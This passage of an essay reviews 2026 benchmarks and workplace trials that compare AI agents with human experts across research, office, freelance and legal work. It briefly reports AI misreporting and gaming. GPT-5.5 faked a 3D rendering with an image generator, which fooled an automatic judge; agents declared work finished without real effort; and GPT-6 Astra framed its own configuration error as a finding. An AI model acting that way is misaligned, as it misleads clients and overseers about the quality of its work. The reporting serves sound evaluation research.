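The second column is closer than the first to what Ngo meant by "beats", and there Opus 5.5 leads by only 14%. Compute efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The baseline is high, though, because it is the best of about three experts on each task.

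Jaffe and Sherburn found no point at which the experts overtake Opus 5.5. When they cut every run off at a set time limit, the model was 2.0 to 2.4 times as efficient as the experts at every limit from 10 hours up. They also saw no clear sign that the experts would catch up with a budget above 40 hours. In 2024, by contrast, people gained on the agents as the budget grew.

Equal budgets would favour the model even more. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, about 3% of the $9,123 for an expert's run, including pay. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the same ratio for tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon on METR's suite. For the price of one expert, a lab could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result, but it is unclear how much that would help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient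 for 53% more money, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

The fixed coding agent removes the models' advantage in programming speed and gives every expert a capable programmer, so the human side is in effect a person with an AI assistant. But the experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that left too much open, which happened 5.6 times per run for the experts and 0.5 times for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the rules, so they probably didn't hurt the experts' results much.

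Whether a model directs the coding agent or does everything itself seems to make no difference to its efficiency. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts when it directed the agent and 0.80 times as efficient when it worked alone. Nobody ran the same comparison for the experts, and some of them might have noticed more if they had been able to read the code.

The experts were better at one part of the job, telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

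### One model, two results

Both 2026 experiments tested Claude Opus 4.8 on nearly equal budgets, since 67 hours of work at METR's wage costs about $10,000. It tied with the best expert on the new tasks but made less than half the progress people would have made on the speedrun.

Prior knowledge probably explains much of this. The experts in *TasteVal* had read up on their field but had never seen the task. The speedrun's contestants had worked on one short program for months. One of them needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the code and the rules, and about 10 minutes for his last, though he said the last wasn't typical. If his first record was average for the six in the interviews, it was worth 1.6%, almost exactly what Opus 4.8 found. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model did about as well as newcomers in both experiments and lost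 only to people who already knew the program well. The same gap separated contractors from maintainers in METR's own code repository.

Both experiments also pushed the agents to keep working. METR's software nudged them because they often declared themselves finished without trying very hard, and *TasteVal* didn't let them stop before the budget ran out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents could stop when they liked. Both projects ended with less than half of the budget for model use spent. In one, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed course, although it had 110 hours left. An agent's result on a given budget therefore depends partly on whether someone makes it use the budget.

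In all three experiments, agents beat experts on short budgets, at least where a person can achieve something in the time. Agents were already ahead at two hours in 2024, and the best models of 2026 are much stronger. The results differ for longer budgets. On a new problem with a visible score, the best current model stays ahead for more than a week of expert work, but on a problem that people have studied for months, the newest model tested had fallen behind after about three working days.

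### Why the contests are all about AI research

One reason is that METR and the AI companies want to know whether AI will speed up its own development, and Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

The other reason is that the method needs a kind of problem that most professions don't have. METR's conditions include a single agreed measure of success, steady progress in small steps, results that are easy to check, and some record of what people spent to reach the current results. Training a small model meets all of these conditions. A program can score each new attempt within minutes, as many times as needed.

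Agents benefit from seeing their score as they work. On four of the *TasteVal* tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts could also still see their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't. But most work is closer to the version with hidden scoring. No program can tell a lawyer halfway through an opinion that the draft has improved by 1%, and without such a score a tester has to pay other lawyers to compare the drafts.

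## How do current systems do on hour-long and day-long work outside software?

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Each task comes with reference files and asks for a finished product, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. A task takes an expert about 7 hours on average, though the longest take weeks. Other experts in the field compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

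The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won or tied. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Date of result | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (best at launch) | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

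Over seven months, the share of comparisons that the best model lost fell from slightly more than half to 15%. OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models, so it has an interest in the result, but a competitor's model came first when the test launched.

OpenAI tested its November models on a second version of the test, which has longer projects from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. This result compares two models rather than a model with people, so the April figures are still more useful here. The best systems of late 2026 are unlikely to do worse against experts than GPT-5.5 did.

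GDPval compares a model with only one expert on each task, but if those experts are typical of their fields, a little arithmetic shows how the model would do by Ngo's rule. Suppose GPT-5.5 matched or beat every expert on a share f of the tasks, and exactly half of the experts on the rest. Its overall rate would be

f + 0.5 × (1 − f)

which equals 84.9% when f is about 70%. Any other way of getting to 84.9% requires at least as many tasks on which the model matches or beats most experts. So if a tie counts as a pass, GPT-5.5 passed on at least 70% of GDPval's tasks. If ties don't count, it still won more than half of all comparisons outright unless more than 35% of them were ties.

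The main objection to GDPval is that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, though they expect higher scores to go with real usefulness. The scoring also counts a report that is slightly worse than the expert's the same as one with a ruinous mistake, and an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

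### Workers' ratings of 6,000 job tasks

GDPval covers 44 occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered nearly all US occupations but compared models with workers more loosely. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each job, kept those where a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of the time, and wrote examples of more than 6,000 of them. Forty-one models produced answers, and people with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

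Mertens and colleagues then fitted a curve of success against the time a person needs. For a rating of at least 7 the curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

The last two columns below follow from this curve and the matching ones for higher ratings.

| Rating | All tasks | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits (7 or more) | 60.0% | 63% | 57% |
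| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or more) | 49.7% | 53% | 47% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27.0% | 29% | 25% |

Task length makes surprisingly little difference. The drop here is 6 points, while GPT-5's curve on METR's software tasks falls from 66% at one hour to 27% at eight. Part of the flatness may come from errors in the task lengths the raters reported, since such errors would flatten any curve. But they would have to be enormous to hide a slope as steep as METR's.

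The bottom row is closest to what Ngo meant by "beats", and its 27% is far below half. But these figures average over 41 models, many of them small, and the newest date from the third quarter of 2025. On 1.5-hour tasks, the best models' share of answers that needed no edits rose from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in that quarter. The raters also had no human version in front of them, so they judged "better than an average worker's" from memory. With those reservations, the survey and GDPval's first results both show that AI systems in 2025 were not yet beating experts at most hour-long office tasks.

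### Freelance projects, where the same model fails

The *Remote Labor Index*, built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and a price of $200. The average is about 25 hours because some projects are much longer. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success if a client would accept it as at least as good.

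When the test came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for July 2026:

| Model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals 85% of the time on one test and 6% of the time on another, though the two tests use nearly the same scoring rule.

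Project length doesn't explain this. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, and the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center notes that a skilled person can transcribe music quickly but the models still can't do it, while the models finish in minutes some artwork and code that would take a person hours.

The type of product is a better explanation. Most GDPval products are documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many freelance clients want a 3D model, a set of photorealistic images or an animation. One client wanted a redesigned engagement ring. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model without textures, then faked the picture with an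 image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model.

That trick also worked on an automatic judge, which the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models until it agreed with the human evaluators overall. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, between two and three times the true rates. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such judges can track progress. But they are much less reliable for deciding whether a model is as good as a person, and many tests of professional work rely on them.

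The agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery. Fable 5 could spend $150 on a project, not much less than the median client paid a human.

The July results are probably out of date. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, up from 67.5% for Fable 5. On reading printed sheet music, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, against 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Freelance clients pay for both skills. But even if AI succeeded on three times as many projects as in July, that would be just under half. So AI had clearly not reached the 1-day level for this kind of work in the summer, and most likely still hasn't.

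### Online errands

XLANG Lab's successor to OSWorld is the closest match to the errands on Ngo's one-hour list. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim back a work expense by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and looking up an employee number in an old report. A new email arrives halfway through and changes what the claim should say. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by a program.

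In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. Opus 4.8 scored much higher with partial credit, at 54.8%, because each task has about 27 checkpoints and the model usually passed many of them. Complete success is the fairer measure for errands, since an expense claim with the wrong amount is still wrong.

By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. This score isn't directly comparable to June's 54.8% because it comes from a revised version of the test and covers only tasks that work without the internet. On the same version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 70.2%.

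XLANG Lab had two people complete each task to check that it was possible, which doesn't show how often people succeed. Anyone can overlook one receipt out of ten, and a person with a strict one-hour limit would run out of time on most of these tasks. Still, the June systems failed four times out of five, and a careful office worker with enough time would probably do better. On errands of an hour or more, the mid-2026 systems fell short of the 1-hour level. Astra may have reached it on the easier ones.

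### Learning the rules of a new game

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose abruptly in 2026. The benchmark puts the player in a simple turn-based game without instructions, and the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%.

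ARC Prize also gives Astra a second score, 62.7%, for the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the setup that scored 99.9%, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses the history when it gets too long. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down, so 99.9% seems the fairer number for a comparison with them.

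About 500 members of the public played the games first, and ARC Prize took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With its memory intact and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, so it is a somewhat harder standard than the typical player's performance.

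This result differs from Ngo's task because the players were ordinary people rather than experienced gamers, and they got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so each game took around 10 minutes rather than an hour. The games are also small, and their rules are fixed and predictable, even in the ones with guards and patrols. A complicated board game or a real-time strategy game would test more. People are also far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts at ARC Prize's basic rate. Still, Astra beats most people at learning simple new games, and no evidence suggests that experts would do twice as well as the median player.

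### Exams, legal opinions, diagnosis, articles and therapy

Current systems are well past the 1-hour level on ordinary problem sets and exams. Exams suit AI systems about as well as any task could, because the question contains everything the candidate needs, there is a right answer, and nobody can ask the examiner for clarification. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on graduate-level questions from several sciences, while a human expert usually knows one. OpenAI reports that Claude Fable 5.1, using tools, scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. No single person could come close to that score across all the subjects in an hour.

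The evidence on law is mixed. In the survey of job tasks, law had the lowest success rate of any group of occupations. Workers would have accepted 49.8% of the answers without edits, though that average again includes old and small models. The newest evidence comes from 120 assignments in 24 areas of law, set by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. They include reviews of commercial leases, according to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*. A submission has to meet every requirement in the brief, and an invented citation or other material error means a score of zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A law firm would apply a similar standard. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Such a large gap between models released within weeks of each other suggests that models can still improve a lot at this work, and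 that the test is hard enough to measure the improvement.

Harvey's test compares models with each other, not with lawyers. The Vals Index, which combines the testing company Vals AI's results on professional work, has the same limit. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9% on the index, which could be well above or well below what an expert would get, since there are no scores from lawyers or analysts on the same questions. Vals AI also ranks GPT-5.6 Sol tenth of 151 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, but that ranking only compares it with other models.

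Medical test scores are also hard to compare with doctors' work. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and the Claude models between 56% and 61%. OpenAI graded the Claude answers with another model, GPT-5.4, and lists no doctors' scores beside them. Diagnosis from a written case is much like an exam, so a current model could well beat most doctors at it. But much of a real diagnosis happens before the case is written up, when the doctor decides what to ask, notices that the patient is short of breath and chooses which tests to order.

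GDPval is the most relevant comparison for short articles because its occupations include editors and journalists. Its overall rate suggests that editors would often prefer a model's article to a colleague's if the facts were supplied. Reporting is different because it often requires persuading people to share those facts. Readers also disliked the filler and generic conclusions in earlier models' writing, and OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra's prose as having less of both.

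Therapy is the item on Ngo's list that these methods are least suited to measuring. GDPval includes social workers, but its judges compare paperwork. A therapy session produces no document for them to compare, and whether it helped may become clear only after weeks. A proper comparison would randomly assign patients to a therapist or an AI system and follow them for months, and by then a newer model would have replaced the one tested. High scores on written tasks are very weak evidence of how such a trial would turn out.

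### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025 METR tried to put different fields on one scale by estimating how long a person takes to do each task in nine existing benchmarks. The benchmarks covered software, competitive programming, science questions, mathematics contests, computer use, video and Tesla's self-driving software. In science, mathematics and programming, AI systems had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. The self-driving horizon grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

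Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR often had to assume how quickly success falls with length. It borrowed the average from its software tasks, where every doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e to the power 0.6). If all tasks had the median length, the horizon would be

horizon = median length / 2^(ln(failure rate / success rate) / 0.6)

The same formula gives a rough update for computer use. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks on a test where the median task takes 96 minutes, which gives a horizon of 20 minutes. XLANG Lab also reports that the same model finished 83.5% on the older test, where the median is about 2 minutes, which gives a horizon of 13 minutes. The two estimates are fairly close, given that the median task on one test is about 48 times as long as on the other.

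In 2025 the horizon for computer use was between 1 and 2.5 minutes, so it has grown perhaps tenfold. But the software horizon had passed 16 hours by May 2026, which is still 48 to 74 times as long as the horizon for computer use. METR had earlier found a gap of 40 to 100 times, so computer use has improved about as fast as software but hasn't caught up.

The newer data weaken the idea that every field has a time horizon. METR itself excluded fields where length predicts success too weakly, meaning that the odds of failure rise by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of length. Video was one of them. A model could answer questions about an hour-long video almost as well as about a short one, perhaps because each question needs only a few moments of the film. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the factor is about 1.08, so ordinary office tasks fall well short of METR's threshold.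 Taken literally, their curve would give the 41 models a combined 50% horizon of 100 hours, which is not credible. On freelance projects, success does not decline with length.

Ngo forecast that AI would become able to do tasks of similar length at around the same time. That has held up reasonably well within software but not across fields, because the type of work now matters far more than whether it takes an hour or a day.

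### Mathematics

Mathematics is the extreme case on the high side. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which GPT-5.5 had scored 35.4% in April. (Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

Models have also made progress on open problems. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, in a term that nobody had managed to change for more than 80 years.

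Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

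On Ngo's scale, results like these belong at a month or more. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the comparison is now with a whole profession rather than one expert. Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the result was joint work. Famous successes are also a poor sample, since nobody counts the problems that models failed to solve. Neither point casts doubt on the 1-hour level, because a mathematician given one hour for each FrontierMath problem would solve few of them.

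### Which professions are at the 1-hour level?

GDPval's average could hide some weak occupations, but not many. If each of the 44 occupations has equal weight, the arithmetic used above for tasks shows that GPT-5.5 won or tied no more than half of the comparisons in at most 13 of them. In the other 31 or more, it matched or beat professionals most of the time on work that took them about a day. Financial analysts, accountants and administrators are probably among them, since much of their work ends in a spreadsheet or a report. When someone provides the files and a clear brief, current systems have very likely passed the 1-hour level in these occupations, as they have in mathematics.

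Legal work is a borderline case. A model can probably write a better opinion in most areas of law than a typical lawyer could in an hour, but a single invented citation makes the opinion worthless. The low acceptance rate in the workers' survey is consistent with this.

In July 2026, designers, animators, architects and sound engineers were still well ahead of AI systems, as were office workers on tasks that involve several programs. The length of the job has little to do with either gap, so it is hard to predict from an hour-long test when AI systems will be able to do day-long work.

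Doctors, nurses, therapists, teachers and managers spend much of each hour with other people. GDPval can show whether a model writes a good nursing care plan, and the best models probably do, but it doesn't test whether the model would have noticed that the patient wasn't taking their pills.

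## How often do AI agents succeed on tasks from real workplaces?

In nearly every test so far, someone chose the tasks and wrote them up for the purpose. OpenAI now also publishes how often its agents succeed at work that its own researchers hand them on an ordinary day. The newest figures, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from November, count only tasks that the agents completed on their own:

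| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but in October the agents still failed most of these tasks. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, predicts success rates of about 85% and 74% on benchmark tasks of the same lengths.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give more of the breakdown.

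| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Inference and serving code | 25% |

Some of these groups are broad and may overlap. Still, the October success rate was 11 points lower for the longer tasks than for the shorter ones, and 54 points lower for inference code than for monitoring. A person who watches a training run for four hours probably spends much of that time waiting, so a long monitoring job may need less skill than a short piece of code.

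### How OpenAI judges length and success

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI then groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The September analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the November figures use an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

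If 13 in 100 tasks had an unclear result and were left out, the true success rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. The researcher probably abandoned many of the unclear tasks, which would put the true rate in the lower half of that range.

Hidden mistakes would also make the reported rates too high. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take substantial effort to correct, and a classifier may well miss an error that the researcher finds a week later. But the rates could also be too low, because some failures aren't the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and tools sometimes break halfway through a task. Nobody has published enough to say which effect is larger.

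These success rates count only tasks that agents completed on their own. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention, so including assisted successes would have more than doubled the count. Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The unaided rates are closer to Ngo's definition, which doesn't include human intervention.

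### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may stop giving them other tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

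There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. In January, agents at OpenAI mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they did more of everything, but OpenAI highlights notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table.

Suppose researchers delegated only inference code and monitoring, and the agents succeeded at October's rates throughout, 25% for inference code and 79% for monitoring. For the overall rate to rise from 25% to 46%, monitoring would have to grow from none of the work to 39% of it. A change that big in seven months seems unlikely, especially among tasks of the same length, so most of the improvement is probably real.

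The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the two-hour tasks in October may have been harder than those in March.

Regardless of these two effects, the rates cover only delegated work. High-level planning still made up a very small share of what the agents wrote in August. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae, though some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, including those nobody would yet think of giving to an agent. The success rate on all of a researcher's tasks is therefore probably lower than 46%.

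OpenAI's data don't include a human success rate, which a t-AGI test would need. A colleague given the same request, with one attempt and no chance to ask questions, wouldn't always succeed either. The closest comparison is a small survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These researchers work for the company that makes the model, and their choice also reflects that agents can do several jobs at once, which one engineer can't. At their busiest, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at the same time. An agent that fails half the time can therefore be more useful than a reliable colleague, even if it isn't better at any particular task.

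### From success rates to a time horizon

A rough calculation, which OpenAI did not make, puts these rates on the same scale as METR's horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of each range is 2.83 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.66 hours for the longer ones. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the steepness s, so two points are enough to determine it.

In March the odds of success were 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, which means that s = 1 and

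h = 2.83 hours × 0.30 = 0.85 hours

or about 50 minutes. The 80% horizon is a quarter of that, about 13 minutes.

In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length now divided them by only 1.58, so s = log₂ 1.58 = 0.66. The 50% horizon comes to about 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon to

2.2 hours / 4^(1/0.66) = 16 minutes

By this calculation the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

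The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 28, even though the agents had done worse, because the curve would have been steeper. Data on shorter tasks are a better guide. Naam, using OpenAI's more detailed series, also arrives at 16 minutes, but only after adjusting the figure upwards for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools. The unadjusted figure must be shorter, so the extrapolation seems about right or slightly too high.

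Agents with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes could still be reliable at some longer tasks. If there were two equally common kinds of task, and an agent had a 50% horizon of 10 hours on one and 30 minutes on the other, with s = 1 for both, its overall success rate would be 46% at 2.83 hours and 36% at 5.66 hours. That is almost exactly what OpenAI found. The agent's overall 80% horizon would be about 18 minutes, but its 80% horizon would be 2.5 hours on the first kind of task and less than 8 minutes on the second.

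Real work has more than two kinds of task, and errors in the estimated task lengths would also flatten the curve. But success rates range from 79% to 25%, so the mix of tasks is very likely a large part of the explanation. A researcher who knows which tasks agents do well can rely on them for much longer jobs than the average suggests.

For one-hour tasks, the same curve gives success rates of 46% in March and 63% in October. These are also extrapolations, though much shorter ones.

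### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Google DeepMind has published a chart similar to OpenAI's for Gemini 4 Argon, covering a single period. Naam reads it as showing that agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remain involved and the research has not significantly accelerated from end to end. These findings are consistent with agents often needing help, though they don't confirm the nine-minute estimate.

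Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon predicted from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do today and how quickly it is improving.

Naam predicted these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring them, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Multiplying back gives about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's agents and 6.2 hours for Google's, both longer than any 80% horizon METR had measured by May. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A three-point lead should make a horizon about 1.5 times as long, which is close to the ratio between the two predictions.

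Using METR's longest measured 80% horizon, which is 4 hours for Mythos Preview, the gap shrinks to a factor of 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. This probably understates the gap, since OpenAI's agents in October used newer models. The benchmark evidence is also weak in this range. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original suite, though the suite has grown since.

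Comparing horizons at 80% success rather than 50% also makes the gap look larger. If the predicted curve is as steep as Mythos Preview's, an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours means a 50% horizon of about 35 hours, which is 16 times the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI. This gap is half as wide as the one at 80% because OpenAI's mixed workload produces a flatter curve than METR's tasks do.

Naam's claim that the gap keeps widening depends even more on this choice. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon grew by less than a third between March and October, while the horizon on METR's tasks has recently doubled every four months or so. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's. Anyone who needs agents to be reliable across all kinds of research work can fairly say that the gap is widening, but the evidence doesn't support that claim about what agents can do at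 least half of the time.

So the gap is real, but its size is uncertain and the thirtyfold figure is near the upper end.

### Whose time counts

Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. Kwa and colleagues timed people who had relevant expertise but were new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers mostly delegate work on projects they already know. If the estimates of human time are for people who already know the project, a task that counts as ten minutes at OpenAI might count as an hour or more at METR.

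Naam notes that METR put the difference between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist at up to tenfold, but says his gaps are much wider. A tenfold difference would still reduce them to about threefold and fourfold. An 18-fold difference, the top of the 5-to-18-fold range METR found in its own repository, would leave a gap of less than twofold at OpenAI.

Whether this correction is fair depends on whose time OpenAI is estimating. Its September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means any competent engineer, METR's times and OpenAI's are already comparable, and something else must explain the gap. A model that reads the record of a session may not accurately estimate how long an outsider would have spent finding the right file.

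OpenAI's time estimates may also be too low in general. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR had to raise Claude Opus 4.6's estimates of human effort by about 60% to match what the contestants remembered. If OpenAI's estimates are too low by the same proportion, its agents' 80% horizon would be about 26 minutes rather than 16. The speedrun comparison involved one model and six records, so it shows only that such errors can be large.

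METR's task times are useful for choosing between an agent and an outside contractor. An employer who wants to replace an experienced employee needs to know how long that employee would take on the same tasks, and the agent's time horizon is much shorter by that measure.

### When a person checks the work

A program scores the tasks in METR's suite, but managers and colleagues judge most work in a company. People often reject work that passes automated scoring, as happened with the NanoGPT speedrun and the freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety tested.

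A stricter standard of success can shorten a time horizon considerably. Suppose that Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours with s = 1, and that reviewers accept 60% of the work that passes the automatic tests, whatever the task's length. To get half of its work accepted, the model now has to pass the tests 83% of the time, since 0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5. It does that only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, so its 50% horizon falls to a fifth of its former length. It no longer has an 80% horizon, because reviewers accept at most 60% of its work even on the shortest tasks.

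The example crudely assumes that reviewers reject the same share of work at every task length. They would probably accept nearly all of the very short tasks, where little can go wrong besides what the program checks. But the example shows that ordinary pickiness among reviewers could explain much of the difference between METR's figures and OpenAI's, even if both had measured the human times perfectly.

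### AI models try to do Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI ran the most careful test of this kind, giving models its own employees' work and having people grade the results. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. The models got about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

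A rubric listed what Epoch AI would expect of an employee on each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned most of their points on the easier items. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case.

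The failures often came from poor judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An employee given the same job made a clean, simple chart.

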